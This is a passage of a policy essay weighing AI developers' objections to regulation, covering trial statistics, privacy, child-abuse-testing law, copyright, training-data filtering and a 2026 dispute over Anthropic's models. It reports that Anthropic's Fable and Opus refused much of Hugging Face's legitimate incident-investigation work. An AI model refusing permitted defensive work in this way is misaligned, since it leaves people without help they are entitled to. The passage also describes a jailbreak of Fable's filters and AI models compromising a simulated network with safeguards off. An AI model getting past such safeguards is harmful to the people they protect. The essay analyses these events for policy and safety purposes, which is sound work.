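Utah can end the trial at any time, but a stopping rule agreed in advance is harder to ignore. Suppose the trial must stop if the AI seriously harms two of the first 1,000 patients. If the true rate of harm is one in 10,000, this rule will wrongly stop the trial less than 1% of the time. If the rate is one in 500, the rule will stop it about 59% of the time. The rule would therefore miss many dangerous systems, so the regulator should also act on less serious warning signs.

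A fixed end date prevents a temporary waiver from becoming permanent by neglect, but it has to leave enough time for the test, because a trial can easily end before it reaches the phase that matters. Doctronic's 12 months began in October 2025, but its service didn't start until January 2026.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Even a well-designed sandbox can say little about rare harms. If a harm occurs in a proportion *p* of uses, the chance that *n* independent uses will all avoid it is

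(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually set the chance of such a record to 5% and solve for *p*. When *n* is large, the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 uses without a death, the true rate could still be almost one in 1,000.

The first two phases of Doctronic's agreement originally covered 1,250 patients. If none of them came to serious harm, the true rate could still be about one in 417, or 2,400 people in a million. If the true rate were one in 10,000, there would be an 88% chance that none of the 1,250 would be seriously harmed.

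Showing that the AI is as safe as doctors is even harder. Suppose renewals by doctors seriously harm one patient in 10,000. Even if the AI seriously harmed no one, the trial would need about 30,000 patients to rule out a higher rate. But an AI exactly as safe as the doctors would have only a 5% chance of treating 30,000 patients without seriously harming any, so the trial would need many more patients and a direct comparison of the two rates.

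The 3/*n* rule also assumes that somebody notices every harm. Doctronic only has to report harms it knows about, and a patient who has a bad reaction may go to hospital without telling the company. If half of all harms go unnoticed, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*.

The rule also works only if each use is an independent chance for something to go wrong. But the same software serves every patient, so one faulty update could give thousands of people the wrong advice on the same day. Regulators could learn almost nothing about that risk from the clean record before the update.

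A sandbox would produce too little evidence to show that the risk of catastrophe is acceptably low. If ten AI companies operated under relaxed rules for two years without a catastrophe, the regulator would have 20 company-years of evidence. The risk could still be about 14% per company per year, far more than any government should accept. Adding more companies would make the estimate more precise, but would also expose the public to more of the danger the trial was meant to measure.

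A regulator can instead count near misses, such as cases where a model gets past one of its safeguards. These are more common than catastrophes, so a trial can measure them. But to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from near misses, the regulator must also know how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe, which it can't learn from the sandbox.

### Which objections suit a sandbox?

Suppose the rule that makes banks delete payment records after 30 days has been in force for years. The bank that wants to keep them longer to catch fraud no longer has old records to test its system on, so an audit can't settle the question. A regulator could let the bank keep a year of records for half its customers, chosen at random. With 5,000 attempted frauds in each half, a rise in the detection rate from 80% to 86% would be far too large to be due to chance. Customers would report most of the frauds the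 bank missed. If the trial went badly, the bank could delete the records and compensate the victims of any theft.

An AI developer that wants to keep old conversations to catch attackers would be harder to test in this way. Nobody would report the attackers it missed, so the regulator could only count the accounts the developer banned. Suppose it banned 1,000 accounts in the half with old conversations and 940 in the other half. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 86, so the trial might well miss a real benefit. If the records still exist, an auditor can get a much clearer answer by running the detection software twice on the same accounts, once with the old conversations and once without. The regulator should save the sandbox for cases where the rule has already destroyed the evidence or prevented its creation.

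A sandbox is best for testing claims about harms that are frequent enough to measure, affect people in the trial and can be put right afterwards. Utah's office follows part of this principle, since it is less willing to test a product if a wrong answer would do great harm or be hard to undo. Driverless cars are a difficult case because deaths are rare and irreversible, but companies can drive enough miles to measure how often less serious crashes happen.

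A sandbox can't test whether a developer could safely release a model able to help someone make a biological weapon. Two years without an attack would be very little evidence of safety, and an attack would kill people who had never agreed to take part. If the developer had published the model's parameters, the regulator could end the trial but could not get back the copies people had downloaded.

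## Do limits on data make AI less safe?

AI developers and their allies have argued that privacy law stops them from testing for discrimination, that laws on child abuse images stop them from checking their safeguards, that deleting old conversations hides misuse, and that copyright law could make the United States lose its lead over China. Legislators have written exemptions in response to the arguments about discrimination and abuse images. The evidence for the other two arguments is much weaker.

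### Testing for discrimination

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to look for a disease in scans, and 1,000 of the patients turn out to have the disease. Of these, 800 belong to the ethnic majority and 200 to a minority. Two different systems might perform like this:

| | Cases missed among 800 majority patients | Cases missed among 200 minority patients | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 80 (10%) | 60 (30%) | 140 (14%) |
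| **System B** | 112 (14%) | 28 (14%) | 140 (14%) |

Systems A and B each miss 140 cases of a disease. System A misses it three times as often in minority patients as in other patients, while System B misses it equally often in both groups. A hospital that doesn't know its patients' ethnicity can't detect this difference because it can compare only the totals.

The hospital could guess ethnicity from patients' addresses. But if the guesses were right for 80% of each group, System A would appear to miss 20% of minority patients and 11% of the others, which hides more than half of the real gap. The objection therefore meets the second condition, that the activity reduces harm, at least if the hospital acts on what it finds.

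The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids companies to use data on ethnicity, religion, health and a few other sensitive subjects. It makes an exception for explicit consent, but a hospital that wanted to test its system on past patients would have to find them and ask, and those who refused might differ from those who agreed. The ban doesn't cover age or sex, so a company can't use it to explain why it has never checked its system for bias against women.

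The EU anticipated the problem when it passed the AI Act in 2024. Article 10(5) let developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if artificial, anonymised or other data would not work. They had to limit who could see the sensitive data, keep it from other companies and delete it after correcting the bias.

This exemption did not cover an employer that bought such a system, even though the employer's applicants might differ from the people the developer had tested it on. It also left out systems that the Act did not class as high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to fill both gaps through the Digital Omnibus, the amending law that also postponed the EU's AI sandboxes. Its new Article 4a would cover both the developers of AI systems and models and the organisations that use them, whatever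 the level of risk, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The exemption would also let many more organisations hold lists of people's religions and illnesses. This was a central concern in the January 2026 joint opinion of the EU's data protection authorities, according to Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. The authorities accepted that undetected bias can hurt people and that testers sometimes need sensitive data. But they wanted the EU to limit the exemption to cases where bias could do serious harm, and to keep requiring that any use of sensitive data be strictly necessary. Because their job is to protect privacy, their partial agreement is stronger evidence for the objection than a developer's claims.

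The final law took effect on 27 July 2026 and allows this use of sensitive data only when strictly necessary, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 10(5) belonged to a set of duties that were due to start six days later, so no developer had a chance to show that the original exemption was too narrow.

The objection justified an exemption but not a general loosening of privacy law. Since 2018, Britain, whose privacy law closely resembles the EU's, has let organisations use sensitive data to monitor equal treatment. Testers also don't need everyone's data. With 200 sick patients from each group, the hospital would probably measure System A's 20-point gap as somewhere between 12 and 28 points, which is enough to know something is wrong.

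Article 4a permits companies to test for bias by ethnicity and religion but doesn't require it. If privacy law was what held them back, they should now start testing, and regulators can ask them in a year or two whether they have.

### Testing for child abuse images

The most direct way to test whether an AI model will produce child sexual abuse material is to ask for it. If the model complies, the tester may have committed a serious crime.

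In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), writing as a British Home Office minister, said that companies were "legally blocked" from running such tests or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to find and remove abuse images online, agreed that the law made testing difficult (IWF, 2025). Its view is more persuasive than a developer's because the charity has strong reason to want strict laws against these images.

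Developers can reduce the problem by removing child sexual abuse images from their training data. But this may not be enough to stop a model from producing new ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Developers can also run tests that are legal, such as checking whether a model will digitally undress a consenting adult. These tests can expose weak safeguards in general, but can't show whether the additional protections for children work.

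Sections 111 and 112 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against specified criminal charges. The defence can cover tests for child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. This material stays illegal for everyone else. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees to recover its costs and withdraw the authorisation. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that testers who break the conditions may face a fine, and that Parliament must approve the regulations.

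The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until the government makes the regulations and authorises testers, which the government does not appear to have done yet. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) plans to consult companies, police, academics and child safety groups on the conditions, which should keep material from leaking and protect researchers' wellbeing. Some delay is reasonable because a mistake could put more abuse images into circulation, but developers who test their models in the meantime face the same legal risk that Hanson described in 2025.

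One member of the House of Lords complained that the measure was "permission, not obligation", according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*. An amendment would have required developers to assess the risk and act on it within 14 days. The complaint was fair, because a developer that would rather not know what its model can do has no reason to apply for authorisation. But the government must make testing legal before it can require developers to test.

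It is hard to say how many images the tests will prevent. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the charity identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before. It also explains that offenders adapt ordinary models themselves, sometimes by training them on abuse images. A developer's tests can't stop someone who has already downloaded the model, but the developer could decide from the results not to publish the next one in the same form.

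In the United States, Arkansas law protects people who test models in this way, but it can't shield them from federal prosecution. Federal law offers a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them, but that is little help to a tester who needs to run thousands of prompts. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a tightly written exemption. She compares developers' position to that of security researchers before 2022, when the Justice Department promised not to prosecute them, according to Newser.

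OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for a similar "good-faith" protection. State laws can't fix the federal problem, and a loosely written state law might excuse a developer who carelessly released a model and called the release a test. The protection should cover the test itself but not what the model does after release.

In May 2026 the Senate took up a related bill that would limit the liability of certain organisations that store abuse material for law enforcement, according to Congress.wiki (2026). Another bill would protect companies that screen their training data for such material under new guidelines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. Storing this material and screening for it are both different from testing what a finished model will produce.

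Pfefferkorn's argument gained attention after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. About 23,000 depicted children, according to NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse Real Consequences*. This is poor evidence that the law prevented xAI from finding the fault, because more than 99% of the images did not depict children. xAI could have discovered how readily Grok sexualised photographs by testing it legally on pictures of consenting adults.

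The case for an exemption is still strong. The law deters a useful test, and a government can permit that test without legalising anything offenders do. A small number of supervised testers will probably cause much less harm than an unsafe model with millions of users.

### Keeping users' conversations

Developers may need old conversations to catch attackers who spread their questions over several months. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken public positions on how long to keep conversations, but neither seems to have published a measurement of how many attackers it would miss without the older ones.

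In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products to let it train models on their conversations. If they agreed, it would keep their conversations for five years instead of 30 days. One reason it gave was safety, because the data would improve the software that detects misuse. Anthropic was changing its own policy, not objecting to a law, but a company could use the same reasoning against a legal limit on how long it keeps data.

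One weakness in this reasoning is that attackers can opt out. Anthropic kept the 30-day period for users who refused to let it train on their conversations, so the new policy gave it longer records mainly of people who didn't mind sharing them. The policy also excluded business customers, whose accounts criminals can misuse too. A policy designed to catch attackers would presumably have based retention on how suspicious each user was.

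Anthropic already had a policy close to the narrow exemption that an auditor might recommend for suspicious accounts. It could keep conversations for up to two years if its software had flagged them as violations, and the software's scores for up to seven.

Old conversations from honest users could still help, because detection software needs harmless examples to learn what not to flag. Anthropic could test how much they help by training the software on one year of conversations, then on five years, and comparing the results. Without such a test, the five-year period fits the company's need for training data better than the danger from attackers. Anthropic's safety argument may still be sincere, since the same records can serve both purposes.

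OpenAI appears to have taken the opposite side in the New York Times' copyright case against it. In May 2025 the judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper wanted them as possible evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. OpenAI objected that this would break its promises to users, because it normally removed deleted conversations within 30 days. The court rejected the objection, and the duty to preserve new conversations lasted until late September.

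OpenAI was right that the order reduced its users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a company can't leak records it has already deleted. But OpenAI also had a financial reason to oppose the order, because the records could have helped the Times win damages. It still kept conversations that users had not deleted, and could train on many of them to improve its products unless the user had opted out.

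Each company's position matched its commercial interest, so a regulator can learn little from either about whether short retention periods are dangerous. OpenAI's conduct is a little more informative. The company was willing to promise deletion within 30 days, except for records it needed for security or legal reasons. If it later tells legislators that a similar law would deprive its security team of data it needs, they should ask what has changed.

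A legal limit may also be less strict than the objection assumes. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, but doesn't set a fixed period. A company that can show why it needs a year of records to catch attackers has a good argument for keeping them. If a law does set a fixed limit, the obvious remedy is to exempt records from flagged accounts and ban companies from using those records to train commercial models.

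The order against OpenAI also created records that could have been used to test the claim. For more than four months, the company had to store conversations it would normally have deleted. With the court's permission, an independent auditor could have checked these conversations for attackers OpenAI had missed and reported only the number. OpenAI had good reasons to restrict access to the records, but this test would not have required publishing any conversations.

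### Copyright and national security

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. The company asked the government to protect developers' ability to train on copyrighted work under "fair use", the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Lehane, who signed the submission, called this a matter of national security. If Chinese developers could use the data and Americans could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

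The argument is strongest if American courts ban training on most books and journalism while Chinese developers continue to copy them. American models might then fall behind, and the people who defend hospitals and power stations would have worse tools than the people attacking them. But this argument holds only if a ban is likely, the missing text matters a great deal, and American developers have no other way to get it.

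The courts have not banned training on copyrighted works. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on training with copyrighted books. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not produced the right evidence, though he thought that training without permission would often be illegal. He also rejected the idea that rulings for authors would stop the technology. If companies needed the works as badly as they said, he wrote, they would "figure out a way to compensate copyright holders".

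Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims about pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. It raised $13 billion from investors the same month. The settlement shows that a leading developer could pay authors a large sum and continue to build frontier models. But it was compensation for past copying, so it can't be used to estimate what licensing every useful text would cost.

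Researchers have also measured what a model loses without copyrighted text. In 2025 a group led by EleutherAI trained two models with seven billion parameters each, using only text that was out of copyright or that its owners had licensed for free use. The models performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of the same size, trained with a similar amount of computing power, but worse than newer models trained on far more text. The test supports OpenAI's view that access to more text helps, but it gives little evidence of how far a frontier model would fall behind if its developer could pay for licences.

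American law already provides a narrower remedy for the security problem. The government can authorise its contractors to use copyrighted works, and the owners can then claim compensation only from the government. If the armed forces need a model trained on books that developers can't license, the government could use this power and pay the copyright owners. OpenAI's proposal would also have helped every company that makes a commercial chatbot.

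The White House's AI plan of July 2025 did not include a copyright exemption, although President Trump said when he announced it that developers could not be expected to pay for every article. Some members of Congress have instead proposed a bill that would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out which of their works a developer had trained on. The bill had not moved beyond introduction by June 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

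OpenAI's objection therefore fails the third condition, and OpenAI has not shown that it meets the first two. Congress may still have good economic reasons to let developers train without paying, but it should weigh those against the losses to writers and publishers, even if OpenAI calls the question one of national security.

### When less data makes a model safer

All four arguments assume that access to more data helps developers make AI safer, but some kinds of data make it less safe. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about biological threats from a model's training data would make the model less dangerous.

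O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filtering software first flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a second program could then select which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subject, and the researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

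Developers usually make models safer by training them to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further and remove the refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether further training could also put dangerous knowledge back into their filtered models, using up to 10,000 rounds of training and 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, on the subject. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards had been added later.

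Filtering did not make the models harmless. They could still use the missing information if someone included it in a prompt or let them find it with a search tool. The models were also much smaller than frontier models, and frontier models might infer some of what the filter had removed.

A similar experiment at Anthropic in 2025 had a smaller effect. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, where guessing would score 25%, filtering lowered a model's score from 33.7% to 30.8%. This cut the model's margin over guessing by about a third.

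In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford published evidence that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model had about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000th of the computing power. This makes it less likely that the results of *Deep Ignorance* apply only to small models, though Rathi and Radford's largest model was far smaller than a frontier model.

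These experiments don't show that privacy or copyright law makes AI safer. The researchers chose what to remove because it was dangerous, whereas copyright law would remove a harmless novel and leave a dangerous paper that anyone may copy. Filtering also removes some biology that helps scientists develop vaccines.

Removing harmful material can even backfire. In 2025 Kenneth Li and colleagues found that including some text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts, in a model's training data made it easier to train the model afterwards to avoid abusive language. This may be because a model needs to recognise an insult to avoid it. That reasoning doesn't apply to instructions for making weapons, since a model can refuse to help make a weapon without knowing how to make one.

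A developer can often get both benefits by leaving dangerous text out of the model it releases and using that text to train a separate detector, which it keeps on its own computers. If a government restricts such data and developers object that they need it to recognise dangerous requests, the government could exempt detectors. This would meet the objection without putting the knowledge into a model that anyone can download.

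## Do limits on who may use a model make people less safe?

Governments can restrict both the data that goes into a model and the use of the finished model. Opponents of limits on use argue that attackers will ignore them or use another tool, while defenders will obey them and lose their best tool.

Saxe (2026), a security researcher, makes the most complete version of this argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so he thinks AI helps them less. They also have little reason to use closed models, whose owners watch for abuse, when open-weight models are only a few months behind. As evidence, he notes that AI tools for deceiving people have existed for years without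 transforming crime. But he wrote this on 1 July 2026, shortly before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. It limited Mythos 5, a successor to the Mythos Preview model it had restricted in April, to trusted partners doing defensive work. It sold Fable 5 to the general public with filters meant to block dangerous requests.

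Researchers at Amazon soon found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Jassy also told Bessent that other companies' models worried him.

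Accounts of what happened the next day conflict. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models without explaining the threat, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Officials also complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)).

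Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model. Like the 2015 draft rule on intrusion software, the directive applied to foreigners inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Peter Swire, a former adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, said the government's real goal was to block Americans too.

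David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that the government acted because Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who gave another reason, that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. But officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. After they approved a list of 111 organisations, Anthropic told them it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecommunications firm's access soon after the government asked.

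On 14 June, a group of security experts published a letter asking the government to lift the directive. It had 54 signatures at first (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*) and soon had more than 100 (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*). The signatories argued that other models could find the same kinds of flaws, and that taking the best models from defenders was dangerous.

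The government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable new models. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter stops harmless coding requests more often than before.

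### Who signed the June letter?

Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in these models. Some worked for security companies such as Sophos and Veracode, and others for Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI models run on. But their interests did not all favor the same outcome. Veracode sells software that checks code for flaws, so it could lose customers to a model that does the same job, or it could build the model into its own product. The signatories also disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI at all, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. That makes their agreement about this directive more informative.

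Anthropic had privately shown the research behind the directive to one signatory, who created Microsoft's programme for rewarding people who report flaws. The research was important evidence, but Anthropic had chosen who would see it.

Matthew Ferren, who previously worked on cyber strategy at the US Defense Department, similarly concluded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that the restrictions risked wasting what Brockman called the "defenders window".

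Anthropic was in an awkward position because it had kept Mythos from the public on safety grounds. Some critics thought it had helped bring about the ban. The Financial Times counted about five words on risk, regulation or restrictions in every 1,000 that Anthropic published in 2026, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). But Anthropic's gravest warnings were about Mythos without filters, and the government was reacting to a fault in Fable's filters. Anthropic and the government agreed that not everyone should have Mythos, but disagreed about who should choose the users and how much evidence the government needed before it overruled the company.

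### What did defenders lose?

The signatories' two main arguments seem to conflict, because if other models can find the same flaws, defenders should lose little when two models become unavailable. The arguments are consistent only if Fable and Mythos are considered separately.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's research. In one case, Amazon had also got Fable to write code showing how an attacker could use a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. The jailbreak therefore seems to have given attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The government issued its directive a day after Jassy's call and has not published a test of its own.

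Fable was not much use to defenders either, because its filters sent most security questions to a weaker model. Defenders' main loss was Mythos 5, which had far fewer safeguards to bypass. Mozilla's Firefox team had used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws and fixed them all in one version of the browser. Two versions earlier, a less capable Anthropic model had helped the team find 22 security-sensitive bugs. The comparison is rough because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws an attacker would have found. It is still good evidence that access to such a model helps defenders fix flaws.

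The objection to the directive meets the first condition, because the directive stopped defenders from using both models. It meets the second for Mythos, but barely for Fable. It fails the third, because the government could have let organisations it trusted keep using Mythos while Anthropic repaired Fable's filter. Officials did nearly the same thing two weeks later. They could also have dealt with the suspected Chinese access by removing suspect organisations from the list.

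The fourth condition is harder to judge because nobody has counted the attacks the directive prevented or the repairs it delayed. If officials believed the danger was serious, they had good reason to act first and test afterwards, but they should have set a deadline of a few days for the tests. The signatories went too far when they wrote that there was no "real risk to justify it", since they probably could not know what officials had learned about Chinese access.

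### Marginal risk and the speed of repair

Anthropic's defence of Fable depends on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = risk if the model is available − risk if it is not

After the directive, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that uses the same idea. A jailbreak gets a low score for "capability gain" if weaker models can already do what it unlocks. The overall rating also depends on how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work an attacker must do and how easily people can find the technique.

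If regulators compare each model only with its predecessor, they can miss a growing danger. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the number of successful attacks by 7%. Each increase looks minor, but together they nearly double the number of successful attacks. Regulators should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available two years earlier.

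Marginal risk also depends on how fast defenders repair the flaws a model finds. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software. Attackers can use each flaw from the day they get such a model until defenders repair the flaw. The table gives this exposure in "flaw-months", where one flaw-month is one flaw open to attackers for a month. If defenders repair 200 flaws a month and attackers get the model at the same time as defenders, the number of open flaws falls from 1,000 to zero over five months. An average of 500 flaws are open during that time, so the exposure is 2,500 flaw-months.

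| | Defenders repair 200 flaws a month | Defenders repair 50 flaws a month |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone gets the model at once** | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| **Defenders get it four months before attackers** | 100 | 6,400 |
| **Defenders get it three months before attackers** | 400 | 7,225 |

A four-month head start for defenders removes 96% of the exposure if repairs are fast, but only 36% if they are slow. If a ban then shortens that head start to three months, the remaining exposure quadruples in the fast case and rises by 13% in the slow one. If nobody can use the model until attackers build their own, defenders get no head start, and the exposure is the same as in the top row but comes later.

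Saxe's argument therefore holds for a rule that stops defenders without slowing attackers. But it doesn't justify giving everyone a model at once, because that gives up the defenders' head start. Ferren cites estimates that the leading Chinese models are three to eight months behind the American ones, so a head start of four months is realistic.

Some organizations can fix software flaws much faster than others. Mozilla can send Firefox users a fix within days, but a hospital may own a scanner that its manufacturer no longer updates. A company that says limiting who may use its model will weaken defenders should therefore have to show how quickly its users fix the flaws they find.

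### What does access add for an attacker?

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which nearly all attackers could afford.

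The test favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, going from no successes to success in every completed run is a large marginal gain. In June, Anthropic could argue that older models did the same things as the jailbroken Fable. OpenAI could not argue this about Astra without its safeguards, and did not try to. In September it rated the model's cyber abilities "critical" and said it would at first limit the strongest of them to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

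The institute did not test whether defenders gain more than attackers. To test this, it could build 20 similar networks and give defenders a month with the model to repair ten chosen at random. If the model then broke into all ten unrepaired networks but only three of the repaired ones, early access would have prevented seven break-ins.

The best evidence for biology is a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). It found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. This suggests that mid-2025 models added little risk from beginners, because practical laboratory work is hard to learn from a chatbot.

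But a trial can find "no significant difference" when a real difference exists. Suppose half of the novices had help from AI, and 20% of the others would complete the tasks. A trial of this size could easily miss an increase to 30% among those with help. The models are also more than a year old, and the trial didn't test what a trained biologist could do with a better one. A regulator could use the trial as evidence against a claim that those models made novices dangerous, but not as evidence that current models need no limits.

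### The open-weights letter

In July the dispute moved to models that anyone can download. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed nearly as well as the leading American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

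Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes both economic and safety arguments. Its signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also argue, as Mozilla did in 2024, that outsiders can test open models more easily. But they accept that a developer loses control of a model after publishing the weights, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

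Many of the signatories would profit from open models. The State of AI points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models. Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed models and would gain if Washington restricted foreign open-weight rivals, so their support is better evidence than Nvidia's. It is only slightly better, because signing required little of them and committed them to nothing.

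The best example of the letter's safety argument came from Hugging Face, which had also signed it. When the company investigated the July break-in, it first tried commercial models, but their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai and ran it on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

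Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and it had added the stricter filter after the June directive. No government had ordered those refusals, but a regulator who demands fewer jailbreaks should expect more of them, and should ask companies to measure how often they turn away real defenders.

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting to protect its closed models from competition. Three days after the letter came out, Amodei replied for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic would gain from such a ban, so his argument against it is a strong reason to doubt that the ban would improve safety.

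Amodei asked instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He doubted that wider access always helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as his main example. An attacker with a good enough model might make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. In the table's terms, biology has a very slow repair rate, so giving everyone the model at once would be especially dangerous.

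The Next Web compared the letter with Anthropic's complaint in June that the government was restricting an ability that other models already had. The comparison is partly fair, because in both cases a limit would mostly affect people who obey the law. But Anthropic could add a new filter to Fable within weeks of learning about the jailbreak. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded, so it has a stronger reason to test the model before release.

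The signatories have a good objection to a ban on using Chinese models, which would have taken away the tool Hugging Face used and done little to stop attackers. But they also warn against "premature restrictions on open models" in general, and their evidence doesn't show that a safety test would take defensive tools away from anyone.

### The cryptography dispute

In December, the argument turned to AI companies' internal research. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption, and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

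VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told officials they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken commonly used encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

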